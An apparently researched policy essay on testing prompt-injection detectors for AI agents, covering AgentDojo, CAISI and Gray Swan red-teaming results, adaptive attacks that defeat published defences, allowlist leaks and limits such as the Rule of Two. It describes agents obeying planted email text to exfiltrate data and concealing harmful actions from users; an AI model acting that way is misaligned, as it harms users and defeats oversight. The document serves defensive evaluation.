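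Raising an alarm when either detector flags a text would catch more attacks but also add false alarms. With two independent detectors, the false positive rate would rise from 1% to 1.99%. More complicated combinations can do worse. In *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026), a system that combined several detectors of AI-generated images had 9.4 times the false positive rate of a single detector. If 1% of images were AI-generated, 13% of the combined system's alarms would be correct, compared with 57% for the single detector.

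A text detector works better with a check that uses different evidence, such as the labels on the data in a tool call. A colleague's email that says "ignore my last invoice" might trigger the text detector but not the label check, because it would not cause the assistant to send confidential prices to a stranger. Both checks can still raise a false alarm on the same input. For example, a harmless README full of commands may look suspicious to the text detector and also lead to unusual actions that trigger the second check. A standard should therefore require vendors to run the whole combination on the same harmless tasks and the same attacks and report the measured error rates, rather than estimate them by multiplying the rates of the separate detectors.

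## Testing a detector against attackers who adapt

A test's error rates apply only to the attacks in that test. A real attacker can find out which defences a company uses and keep revising an email until it works. Attacks developed against a particular defence, called adaptive attacks, often succeed where published attacks fail. However, far more of the evidence concerns whether agents resist hijacking than whether detectors catch it.

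### How AgentDojo scores a hijacking

Much of this evidence, like many of the earlier results, comes from the simulated workplace AgentDojo. *AgentDojo* (2024) introduced it with 97 user tasks and 629 security test cases, each of which pairs a user's task with an attacker's. The user might ask the agent to summarise unread emails and forward the summary to a team leader, while the attacker plants text in one of the emails telling the agent to send calendar entries to an outside server.

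After the run, a short program checks whether the attacker's task is complete. According to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), the program inspects the state of the simulated environment, for instance whether an email went out or money moved. No language model judges the outcome, so the same final state always gets the same score. The attack success rate is the share of cases in which the agent completed the attacker's task.

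Scoring whether an attack succeeds works well for measuring resistance, but it doesn't measure detection. An agent that ignores the planted text gets the same score as one that a detector stops in time, and a detector that raises an alarm without blocking anything has no effect on the score. So a tester has to record alarms separately and match them to the tool calls. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026), which compares 13 models on AgentDojo, already uses the trace of tool calls along with the environment's state, so the tool-call data is available.

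### The CAISI tests of January 2025

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, showed early on how much a score depends on who writes the attacks. Its *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from January 2025, describes tests on an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then among the best models at resisting AgentDojo's attacks. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for this model, using a random selection of AgentDojo's office tasks, and tried them on office tasks they had set aside. The strongest of these succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the banking, travel and chat environments without being adapted to them.

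The model dates from 2024, so the 81% figure is out of date, but the comparison is still useful. The upgraded model resisted the old attacks much better than its predecessor had, so someone who tested it only with those attacks would have concluded that the problem was nearly solved.

CAISI also looked separately at five attack tasks, which ranged from sending a harmless email to a stranger to stealing and deleting the user's largest files and demanding a ransom. The success rate averaged 57% but varied widely between tasks. Getting the agent to run a hostile program succeeded often and could do great damage, while large-scale file theft succeeded less often. The average gives all five tasks equal weight, regardless of how much harm each could do.

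CAISI then tried each attack 25 times, because a language model's output varies from one run to the next. The average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If every try had been an independent draw with a 57% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would have been

1 − 0.43<sup>25</sup>

which falls short of 100% by less than one in a billion. Even a task with a 10% chance per try would have reached 93%.

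The tries were therefore far from independent. Some combinations of attack and task probably worked almost every time and others almost never. For example, if a fifth of the cases were immune to these attacks and attacks on the rest succeeded 71% of the time, the average success rate would be 57% after one try and 80% after 25. A test needs repeated runs to find the cases where an attack works only sometimes, and new attacks to find out whether the immune cases are vulnerable to something else.

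### Two public competitions

Gray Swan AI, a security company, has since run much larger tests in which members of the public compete for prizes. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on one of them, the Agent Red Teaming Challenge of March and April 2025. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempted attacks on agents built on 22 models, in 44 simulated settings such as shopping and healthcare. More than 62,000 got an agent to break its rules, and every model failed at least once on every forbidden behaviour.

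Direct attacks succeeded in 5.7% of sessions and indirect attacks in 27.1%, or 36.8% when the indirect attack aimed to cause a forbidden action. The paper's overall success rate is 12.7% per session, but it would be about 3.4% per attempt. A standard has to specify whether success rates are measured per session or per attempt.

Gray Swan kept 4,700 of the successful attacks as a benchmark and ran them on 19 models, including two that had not been in the competition. With one query per behaviour, the attacks succeeded on 20% to 60% of the behaviours, depending on the model. With ten queries per behaviour, they succeeded on nearly all of the behaviours for most models.

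The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena followed in late 2025 and is more relevant to a detection standard. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (March 2026) that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. A participant controlled one piece of outside data, such as an email or a code comment. An attack succeeded if the agent performed a specified harmful action and its answer to the user showed no sign of it. A program checked the action in most scenarios, and a language model usually judged the answer.

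CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports 8,648 successful attacks, including at least one against every model. The success rate per attempt was 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 4.8% for Moonshot's Kimi K2. Among Anthropic's models, it was 1.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.0% for Sonnet 4.5 and 0.5% for Opus 4.5. Capability explained little of the variation between models. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar scores on a test of scientific knowledge, but attacks on Gemini succeeded nearly twice as often.

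The rates look low partly because an attack counted as successful only if the agent both performed the harmful action and hid it. Gemini 2.5 Pro performed the action in about 16% of attempts and hid it in about half of those. The published figures imply that Opus 4.5 performed it in about 2% of attempts. The definition of a hijacking proposed earlier doesn't require concealment, so these higher rates of performing the action are the relevant ones.

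The concealment results show that a user who reads only the agent's answer is poor at detecting attacks. They don't show that the attacks would have escaped a detector that reads the trace, which would still contain the harmful tool call. Attackers in the competition also had unusual help, because they could read the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. Gray Swan also asked vendors to switch off their filters, so the results describe models without the detectors that a company might add.

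Dziemian and colleagues then reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. The 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, never worked on Opus 4.5. Overall, 2.5% of the attacks worked on Opus 4.5, compared with 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 53% on Qwen3 VL. The 2025 competition showed the same asymmetry. A tester who collects attacks from a weak model will therefore make a strong one look safer than it is. Attacks that work on a strong model are harder to find, but they are useful for testing almost any model.

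*Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) reports that more effort always produced more successful attacks during the competition. When testers say they found no successful attack, the result therefore means little unless they also say how much effort they put in.

### Defences that had reported near-zero success

The attackers in these competitions faced models, whereas Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked defences, including several detectors, in *The Attacker Moves Second*. They chose 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations, and developed attacks for each one. These attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. The success rate against Meta SecAlign, a method of training models to resist injections, rose from 2% with AgentDojo's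 standard attacks to 96% with the new ones.

Four of the 12 were detectors that scan text. Attacks got past three of them (Protect AI's detector, Prompt Guard and Google's Model Armor) and hijacked the agent more than 90% of the time. PIGuard did better, with attacks succeeding 71% of the time. But it also raised many false alarms in Liu's test, so its better result may come partly from flagging more text overall. The known-answer test from *DataSentinel* failed in every case.

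MELON, which compares the agent's tool calls with those of a second run, failed 76% of the time against attackers who knew nothing about it and 95% of the time against attackers who knew how it worked. An attacker cannot reword an email to hide a harmful tool call from a detector that checks what the agent does, but may still be able to defeat the particular comparison that the detector makes. FIDES and CaMeL, which control the flow of data, were not among the 12 tested.

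These tests are severe. The automated attacks on text detectors received the detector's score after each try, which an outsider sending emails would not normally get, and Nasr and colleagues did not limit computing power. They wanted to know whether each defence could be broken at all, and they warn against using their figures to rank the defences. They still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attacks. For a standard, this means a low success rate on published attacks can't support a claim about determined attackers.

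People were still better than software at finding attacks that worked. On a selected set of cases, an automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants in a human competition collectively succeeded in every case. A test that relies only on automated attacks will probably miss some weaknesses.

### Thousands of copies of the same attack

*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) found that a larger collection of attacks can be less useful than a smaller one, although vendors often cite the number of attacks in a test as evidence of its quality. The researchers used two automated tools to attack a small model, Qwen3-4B, on 560 practice tasks. PISmith broke 69% of the tasks and produced 7,132 successful attacks, while RL-Hammer broke 33% and produced 4,282. The researchers then retrained the model on each collection and tried three unfamiliar attacks on it. In the worst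 case, attackers hijacked the version trained on the larger collection 47.5% of the time and the version trained on the smaller one 27.5% of the time.

He and his colleagues think the tools had found a few tricks that worked and kept rewording them. Both tools reward variety but measure it by differences in wording. When the researchers sorted the attacks by how they redirected the agent, they found few new methods in either collection after the early stages.

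The evidence for this effect is weak. Zorz (2026) reports in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that the difference was 19 hijacked tasks versus 11, out of 40. The larger collection also gave the worse result in two of the other three comparisons, but by only one or two tasks. The experiment was also about training a model, whereas a standard is about testing a detector.

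Duplicates distort a test even if they do no harm in training. Suppose 900 of 1,000 test attacks are rewordings of one trick and the other 100 are spread over nine others. A detector that recognises only the common trick would have a detection rate of 90%, although it misses nine of the ten tricks. Removing exact copies doesn't solve this. The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena compared hashes to remove repeated attacks, but a group of 63 nearly identical ones remained among the successes. Those attacks worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models, so the group belongs in a test, but it should count as one kind of attack.

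### Figures in the developers' system cards

AI developers publish test results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's results vary greatly with the kind of agent. VentureBeat reports that, in the card for Claude Opus 4.6, a coding agent resisted all 200 attack attempts, while a single attempt against an agent using a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time. Later figures come from VentureBeat's *Anthropic's browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged*, from Digital Applied (2026) and from TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*.

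| Model and date of the figures | Test | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Graphical interface, one attempt, no safeguards | 17.8% |
| | By the 200th attempt, no safeguards | 78.6% |
| | By the 200th attempt, with safeguards | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, May 2026 | Browser, per attempt, no safeguards | 31.5% |
| | Browser, with safeguards | 0.5% |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Coding, adaptive attacks | 0.41% |
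| GPT-5.6 Sol, August 2026 | Average of OpenAI's indirect tests | 3.77% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, August 2026 | Average of OpenAI's indirect tests | 3.32% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, August 2026 | Average of OpenAI's indirect tests | 2.94% |

The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena provides an outside comparison of Google's models. Of the attacks that had beaten at least one model in the competition, 16% worked on Gemini 3 Pro, down from 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The other two companies have also released newer models. Anthropic describes Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September, as its most robust model so far on an external benchmark of indirect prompt injection.

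The rows in the table can't be ranked because they come from tests with different agents, attackers and numbers of attempts. Even a single company's figures can be hard to compare. Opus 4.6 had a rate of 0% in its coding test, while the later Opus 4.8 had 2.09% in the coding test reported with Fable 5. The newer model may be weaker, but stronger attacks would explain the difference just as well. VentureBeat also notes that the tests in OpenAI's April card for GPT-5.5 covered only connectors to outside services and used only attacks the company already knew.

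The Opus 4.6 figures repeat the pattern that CAISI found. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would have passed 99% by the 25th attempt, but the measured rate was still below 80% at the 200th. The figures with safeguards are the closest the cards come to testing a detector, but like the figures for Opus 5's auto mode, they don't separate detection from blocking.

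### Measuring resistance and detection separately

*Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer* (Han, 2026) addresses part of this problem by replacing the success rate with four outcomes. The model may refuse the attacker's task, start it and then stop, try to complete it but be blocked by the surrounding software, or succeed. A company can then tell whether the model or the software stopped an attack. However, the four outcomes don't capture whether a detector raised an alarm but let the task continue, so a detection standard must also record alarms.

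The table gives invented results for 10,000 attempts on one agent, with a detector that only raises alarms.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent hijacked | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Agent not hijacked | 9,400 | 400 | 9,800 |
| Total | 9,500 | 500 | 10,000 |

The agent resisted well, since only 2% of attempts hijacked it. The detector flagged 95% of all attempts but only half of the hijackings. This could easily happen in practice, because crude attacks are easier for the detector to catch and for the agent to ignore. A vendor that reported only the 95% would be accurate but would hide the most important failure. The standard should require vendors to report both detection rates, along with the share of attempts that led to a hijacking without an alarm, which is 1% here.

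To fill in such a table, the tester has to set the detector to record alarms without blocking anything. If the detector removed the hostile text first, the tester couldn't tell whether the agent would have followed it. A second run with blocking switched on measures the protection a customer would get.

A strong agent produces few hijackings on which to test the detector. At a success rate of 0.5%, a tester would need 20,000 attempts to collect 100 hijackings. The transfer results suggest a method that needs fewer attempts. The tester can take attacks that beat a strong model, run them on a weaker model in the same agent, and give the resulting traces to the detector. The two models may write and choose tools differently, so the test should still include some hijackings of the strong model as a check.

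### A test procedure for the standard

The tester should first fix and record the alarm threshold and the versions of the model, the developer's instructions, the tools and the detector. If a vendor could adjust the threshold after the attacks began, it could achieve a high detection rate by allowing more false alarms.

The test should have two parts. In the first, the tester runs stored attacks, including whole families that the vendor has never had access to. Iyer held out families this way, though only with synthetic traces. The tester should sort attacks into families by how they redirect the agent, and report the detection rate for each family and the average over families. Dziemian and colleagues identified 27 strategies and found that a typical attempt combined about four, so to hold out one strategy, the tester has to withhold every attack that uses it. An independent body should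 keep the held-out attacks private. There is a precedent in the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, whose organisers gave the full data to CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute and published only 95 attacks, none of which had worked on a closed model.

In the second part, people and automated tools develop new attacks against the particular agent and detector. The standard has to state their budget, because with unlimited effort they would probably always find an attack that works. It should specify the attempts per scenario, the working hours, the computing costs and what the attackers know. One group could have only the feedback that an outsider sending emails would get, and another could have full documentation and the detector's scores. The second group's access is realistic for any product on sale, since an attacker can buy a copy and practise on it. Developing attacks on some user tasks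 and testing them on others, as CAISI does, would show whether an attack works beyond the task it was written for.

The tester should run each attack several times, because many of the competition's winning attacks failed when the organisers reran them on the same model. The tester should then report the success rate per attempt and the share of scenarios with at least one undetected hijacking after 1, 10 and 100 attempts.

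Repeated attempts also give the defender more chances to catch the attacker. Suppose attempts are independent, and each has a 1% chance of hijacking the agent undetected and a 50% chance of raising an alarm. An attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of at least one undetected hijacking, but only about a 2% chance of getting one before the first alarm. The 2% figure applies only if someone would act on that alarm and the attacker hasn't practised elsewhere. The tester should report both figures.

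Testers should also report results separately for each severity level, using the same tool groups for which the company sets its alarm thresholds. A detector that catches 95% of attacks overall but misses most of those that run a hostile program should not pass.

The same test should include harmless controls at the same threshold, both the user tasks without attacks and harmless texts that resemble attacks, such as an ordinary README or a supplier's request for a delivery date. The tester should count false alarms and completed tasks, because an agent that stops whenever it reads something unusual will resist attacks very well but leave harmless tasks unfinished. In one experiment by He and colleagues, retraining Qwen3-4B on attacks lowered the share of harmless tasks it completed from 62% to 49%.

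Programs that inspect the environment should decide whether an attack succeeded, as in AgentDojo. If a program can't decide, as with a misleading answer to the user, and a language model has to judge instead, people should check a sample of its judgments. Nasr and colleagues checked all their successful attacks by hand, since an attack can fool the judge as well as the agent.

Finally, the result should expire when the system changes. A new model, tool, detector version or threshold should trigger a rerun of the stored attacks and the harmless controls, which software can do overnight. A new model should also trigger a new round of adaptive attacks, because the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have passed a test that used only the old ones. A new round costs more than a rerun but is feasible, at least for widely used agents. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the Indirect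 Prompt Injection Arena ran six times between the end of 2025 and August 2026. Each round supplies new attacks for the stored collection.

Even a thorough test can't prove a detector is secure. Nasr and colleagues argue that the most testers can do is try hard to break a defence and fail. A certificate should therefore state what the testers attempted and found, which version they tested, and when. For example, it might report that attackers with full documentation and 100 attempts per scenario hijacked the agent without being detected in 3 of 50 scenarios.

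## Requiring limits on the agent where detection fails

A mathematical proof of security would be stronger evidence than any test, but two recent papers argue that no proof of complete protection can exist for some kinds of system. A standard must therefore also limit what an agent can do when an attack goes undetected.

### Vassilev's argument from Gödel's theorem

In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent set of rules for arithmetic whose proofs a machine can check leaves some true statements unprovable. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) applies this idea to guardrails, the filters and rules that block unwanted prompts. NIST, where Vassilev works, announced the result in June 2026 as a mathematical proof that no finite set of guardrails withstands every adversarial prompt.

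The argument represents the guardrails as a checker, a program that accepts a statement only if it comes with a proof the program can verify. It assumes that prompts can have any length and that the organisation has a policy on which prompts to block. The proof follows a version of Gödel's theorem by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin:

1. The policy blocks infinitely many prompts. If there were a longest one, adding a harmless sentence would produce a longer prompt that the policy should also block.
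2. Choose a number *n*. Only finitely many programs have *n* bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. So there are infinitely many blocked prompts that no program of *n* bits or fewer can output.
3. Write a search program that goes through the blocked prompts and all possible proofs. It stops when the checker accepts a proof that some prompt *x* is one of these, and then it outputs *x*.
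4. The search program needs a fixed amount of code plus about log₂ *n* bits to store *n*, so for a large *n* it is shorter than *n* bits. By outputting *x*, it would contradict the proof it had just found. The checker can therefore never accept such a proof, although the statement is true of infinitely many prompts.

Vassilev concludes that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy, but the four steps do not establish this. The statement the checker cannot prove is about the length of the programs that output a prompt, which is unrelated to whether the prompt is hostile. For example, all four steps apply to a policy that blocks every prompt containing the word "bomb", yet a one-line filter catches all of those prompts. The search program in step 3 also has to list the blocked prompts, so the proof works only if software can recognise them.

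A second theorem covers real models, whose context windows are finite. A complete list of hostile prompts then exists in principle, but a window can hold too many different texts for anyone to test them all.

Vassilev's informal argument, that language is too ambiguous for a finite set of rules, is more convincing. His example is a request to explain how people break bank encryption, which could be about history, academic research or a planned attack. A detector that reads only the request, without information about the task, is bound to get some cases wrong.

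NIST's announcement advises organisations to keep searching for new attacks, update their guardrails against the ones they find, and limit the damage from those they miss. The aim is to make a new attack cost more than attackers can afford. This advice does not depend on the theorem, whose proof gives attackers no method for finding new attacks.

### What a finite rulebook can confirm

*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) gives a firmer proof about a narrower problem. An AI assistant writes programs, and a gatekeeper reads each one and decides whether it may run under a rule, such as never sending a certain file outside the company. The gatekeeper must back each decision with evidence that a machine can check in finite time.

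The proof relies on the halting problem. Alan Turing showed that no procedure can confirm, for every program that runs forever, that it will never stop. For any program *M*, we can write a new program that runs *M* and then sends the file. The new program is safe exactly when *M* never stops, so a gatekeeper that approved every safe program and no unsafe one could confirm this for every such *M*, which is impossible. Violations are easier to confirm, because the gatekeeper can run the program until it sends the file.

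A time limit makes the question answerable, because the gatekeeper can run each program in a sandbox until the limit. But a checker that is always right can't be much faster than this sandbox run on every program. If it were, an attacker could write a program that runs the checker on its own code and then, within the limit, does the opposite of what the checker predicted.

The theorem applies only if the agent submits code in a general programming language with no limit on running time, the rule concerns what the code does, and every approval needs evidence that a machine can check. It does not apply to the email assistant, because the assistant makes individual tool calls and software can inspect each web fetch just before it runs, without predicting everything the assistant will do. The theorem matters more for a coding agent that runs an installation script from a README.

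The theorem also does not give a failure rate. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, of which 1.6% were unsafe. Monitoring each program for eight steps missed up to 30% of the unsafe ones, depending on program length, but monitoring for 128 steps missed none. Random programs are a poor model of what agents write, however. In another experiment, he wrote programs to defeat particular checkers. By contrast, all seven checkers that used less than the full time limit were wrong every time.

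A gatekeeper can avoid the problem by refusing anything it can't prove safe. The verifier for eBPF, a system for adding small programs to an operating system's kernel, works this way, so it rejects some safe programs. Pérez-Acle also advises rule writers to require observable actions. An auditor can confirm from a finite trace of an agent's actions that it logged an approval before its first payment, but not that it will never leak data.

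### A guardrail with a security proof

*Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) claims to prove that an agent can't reach an unsafe state. The system checks actions instead of text. The agent has to express each proposed action in a fixed format, such as a transfer with an amount and a payee. Ordinary software translates the action into a logical formula and combines it with the current state of the system and a set of safety rules. A solver then checks whether all of these can be true together, and the software blocks the action if it contradicts a rule.

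The proof is that the system starts in a safe state and every action that passes the check leads to another safe state, so every state the agent reaches is safe. This result is compatible with both impossibility arguments, because the system has a finite set of actions and the solver never has to interpret the attacker's text. In the supplier attack, a rule against sending confidential data outside the company would block the web fetch no matter how the attacker worded email B.

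The guarantee depends on three assumptions:

- The formal description of each action matches what the action really does, with no side effects left out.
- The agent cannot change the safety rules or the recorded state.
- Every action passes through the check.

Ensuring that the description matches the action is the hardest part. To block the fetch, the software needs an accurate label, of the kind FIDES uses, showing that the web address contains confidential prices. If the label is missing, the solver will allow the theft. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that translating open-ended language into formal terms is still a research problem. The rules also have to cover the specific harm. A fraudulent bill below the payment limit would pass if no rule distinguished it from a real one.

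The experiments used two scenarios, presented as illustrations rather than a statistical test. In one, attackers tried to get around a transfer limit by splitting a payment or changing the rules. In the other, an agent tried over 12 rounds to get data out of a simulated company network. No attack succeeded, and in the transfer scenario the system blocked no legitimate action. The logical check took 0.44 milliseconds on average, so speed is not an obstacle. The results support checking well-defined actions this way, but they provide little evidence about an assistant whose tools can do almost anything.

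### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Simpler limits need no solver. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) names three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. The email assistant has all three. GitHub's official MCP server also had them, since it could read problem reports from strangers, read private code and publish changes. Willison advises avoiding the combination, because removing any one of the three prevents the theft.

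Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this into a design rule. Until detection becomes reliable, an agent should have at most two of these properties in one session:

- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three properties, a person must approve the agent's actions, or the company needs another reliable check. The last property includes changes as well as communication, so the rule also covers attacks that delete files or make payments without stealing data.

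The table applies the Rule of Two and three other common limits to the email assistant.

| Limit | Effect on the supplier attack | Task the assistant gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Read mail only from trusted senders | Email B never reaches the model | Summarising mail from new suppliers |
| No access to company files | The price agreement is safe, but other mail could still leak | Comparing an offer with the price agreement |
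| No web access, and mail only to trusted recipients | The prices cannot leave | Checking a supplier's website, answering strangers |
| Only the access each task needs | A summary task includes no web fetch | Following up on something the employee did not mention |
| Allowlist of outside destinations | The attacker's server is out of reach, unless a permitted site passes data on | Visiting a new supplier's website |
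| Human approval of outgoing requests | The employee can stop the fetch if she notices the prices | Working unattended, such as overnight |

Changing the order of work can reduce these losses. Meta suggests that an agent start with internet access and no private data, then permanently lose its connection before it opens internal systems. The email assistant could fetch a supplier's public price list first, disconnect, and compare the list with the mail and the price agreement. This works only if choosing the right page doesn't require reading the mail first.

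Meta also lists what the rule leaves out, including agents' own mistakes and misinformation in their answers.

### Least privilege and allowlists

Least privilege means giving an agent only the access its current task needs. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) shows why a list of permitted tools and amounts is not enough. In its example, an agent that processes invoices notices that a subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it. The vendor and amount may be within its limits, but renewing would commit the company to a contract that nobody asked for. The guide therefore recommends short-lived credentials for each task and a separate approval for any new commitment.

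David C recommends a stricter rule from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. A stranger is not allowed to open the company's files, so after reading email B the assistant could not open them either. This would stop the attack, but it would also prevent the assistant from checking a new supplier's honest offer against the price agreement.

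An allowlist restricts the agent to approved outside destinations. Willison considers outgoing traffic the easiest of the three capabilities to restrict without making an agent much less useful. But his *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* records several allowlists that leaked data. Anthropic's Claude Cowork could contact Anthropic's own servers, where an attacker with an account could collect stolen files. The default list for Google's Antigravity included a public service that records incoming requests. Salesforce's agent trusted a domain whose registration had expired, so researchers bought it and received the data. A standard should require companies to regularly check whether outsiders can receive data at each approved destination.

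OpenAI offers a version of this limit in ChatGPT, called Lockdown Mode. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT*, the mode switches off some tools and restricts browsing to stored copies of pages, so browsing sends no live requests to outside sites. Planted text in a stored page can still affect the answer. The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft* quotes OpenAI as saying that some risk remains, for example through connected apps. OpenAI considers the mode unnecessary for most users.

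### How well people approve actions

Human approval is the usual safeguard when an agent needs all three capabilities, but people are poor at spotting dangerous actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports a test with 1,053 paid developers. Partway through each session, the testers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 developers (13.6%) refused it. Auto mode, in which a classifier reviews each command, would have blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

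Refusals also fell during the session, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic sells the product that did better, and developers in a paid study may have been less careful than they would be with their own files. Still, the decline is to be expected when almost every request is harmless, and it matches Axelsson's concern about operators who receive too many false alarms.

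Approval should therefore be rare and specific. OpenAI recommends showing the reviewer the proposed effect, the affected resource and the destination. For the supplier attack, the request should display the full web address and warn that the address contains confidential prices. The surrounding software should write this description, because hostile text could influence a description written by the agent. To measure the detection rate of human approval, a standard could also require companies to insert harmless test requests that look dangerous and report how many their staff refuse.

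### Whether restriction or detection should come first

Because prompt injection may never have a complete fix, David C advises designers to assume that an attacker can use any tool the model can call, and to rely mainly on ordinary software to limit the agent's actions. He suggests that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model. Willison is wary of products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, a rate he calls "very much a failing grade" in web security. He argues that even if only 1% of attacks get through, attackers will find them.

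The case for detection is that many useful agents need broad access. A coding agent has to read unfamiliar files, install packages and run commands that nobody can list in advance. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) argues that reviewing every command becomes a bottleneck when sessions last for hours or run in parallel. OpenAI warns that controls that obstruct legitimate work can push staff towards less governed tools. Strict designs such as CaMeL also left many harmless tasks unfinished in tests.

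Anthropic's best evidence for detection comes from Trajectory Labs, which it hired to test auto mode in 72 scenarios that Anthropic had no access to. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models. With only 72 scenarios, though, up to about 4% of similar scenarios could still be vulnerable. Later the same month, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported an attack on auto mode that he said worked 80% of the time (Willison, 2026, *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*). In a few cases, auto mode blocked the agent when it tried to stop the harmful code that was already running.

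The two positions are closer than they look. David C still wants companies to log tool calls, partly because attackers usually need several tries and failed calls can expose the early ones. OpenAI's guide describes using models to review actions, but states that these advisory checks should never be the only protection against effects that must not happen automatically. The two still disagree about what to do when an agent needs access that no detector can fully protect.

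Whether to restrict an agent or rely on detection should depend on the possible harm. A fixed payment limit holds however an attacker words an email, whereas a detector's failure rate on new attacks is uncertain. A company should therefore put restrictions first where it could not absorb the harm. For smaller harms, a ban may do more harm through lost work than the attacks would. Detection also covers what limits miss, such as misuse of a permitted tool or a leak through a permitted site.

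### Tying access to measured detection

OpenAI recommends an "expansion gate", under which a company documents the likely failures and the actions that need approval before it gives an agent more access. A standard could make this numerical. Let *N* be the expected number of attack attempts in a year, *u* the share that lead to a hijacking nobody stops, and *H* the harm from each. If the company can accept an average yearly loss of *L*, it needs

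*N* × *u* × *H* ≤ *L*

Suppose the company receives ten hostile texts a day, or 3,650 a year, and can accept losing €10,000 a year. If 1% of attempts lead to an unstopped hijacking, the agent may act alone only where a hijacking would cause at most about €270 of harm. Reducing that share to 0.1% would raise the limit to about €2,700.

The company should use the highest value of *u* that its test results allow, not the measured average. After 720 independent attempts without a success, *u* could still be as high as about 0.4%, which gives a cap of about €660. To justify a cap of €2,700, testers would need about 3,000 attempts without a success. This rule rewards vendors for thorough testing as well as for good detectors.

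An average is still a poor guide to the risk from a determined attacker, who will concentrate on the most valuable action and keep trying. The standard should therefore exclude some actions from the calculation.

| Possible harm | Example | Condition for acting without approval |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to reverse | Saving a draft | A complete trace and a working detector |
| Below the calculated cap | Paying a small bill from a known supplier | Current test results that support the cap |
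| Above the cap, or irreversible | Sending confidential prices outside | None: the software blocks the action or asks a person |

The agent should have less access when the evidence from earlier testing no longer applies. If the company changes the model or the detector, the agent would lose the middle group of actions until it passes a new test.

The company could also reduce the assistant's access during a task. If email B raised an alarm, the assistant could finish its summary but lose web access and file search until the task ended. A false alarm would then be less disruptive than if it stopped the task. It would still be a nuisance in long tasks, where false alarms are more likely, so the company would need a low false positive rate or a second check that restores access quickly.

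## Checking existing standards against these requirements

A company that deploys the email assistant can already follow several published AI security documents, but none sets the share of attacks a detector must catch. They cover record-keeping and access limits much better than detection.

Five documents come closest to a detection standard. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill et al., 2025) applies NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework to AI systems. In October 2026, NIST, NSA and CISA published ten practices for handling incidents while companies train and evaluate agents. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) is joint guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre and agencies in the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. In Europe, ETSI's EN 304 223 sets baseline security requirements for AI. The EU AI Act is the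 only one of the five that is law.

| | Megas and colleagues: draft Cyber AI Profile | NIST, NSA and CISA: October practices | Australian Cyber Security Centre and partners: May guidance | ETSI EN 304 223 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binding? | No, a draft of voluntary guidance | No, "voluntary" | No | Only through a contract or a law | Yes, for high-risk systems, from December 2027 or August 2028 |
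| Scope | AI systems, including agents | Agents in training and evaluation; may also apply to deployers | Agents based on language models | AI models and systems | High-risk AI systems |
| Records | "detection thresholds and other inference time parameters" | "Collect, Retain, and Analyze Evidence" | Prompts, tool calls, memory, decisions and actions | "shall log system and user actions" | "automatic recording of events" |
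| Detection performance | Inputs and outputs "may be monitored" | "Monitor for Unexpected Activity" | Monitor all agent operations | Operators should analyse logs for anomalies | "appropriate level" of cybersecurity |
| Testing | "prompt tests, adversarial tests", for AI used in defence | "Test and red-team SI control measures" | Agent-specific evaluations, as future work | Security testing before release | "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" |
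| Limits on the agent | "principle of least privilege" | "strict allowlist where possible" | No "broad or unrestricted access" | Only the permissions it needs | Human oversight |
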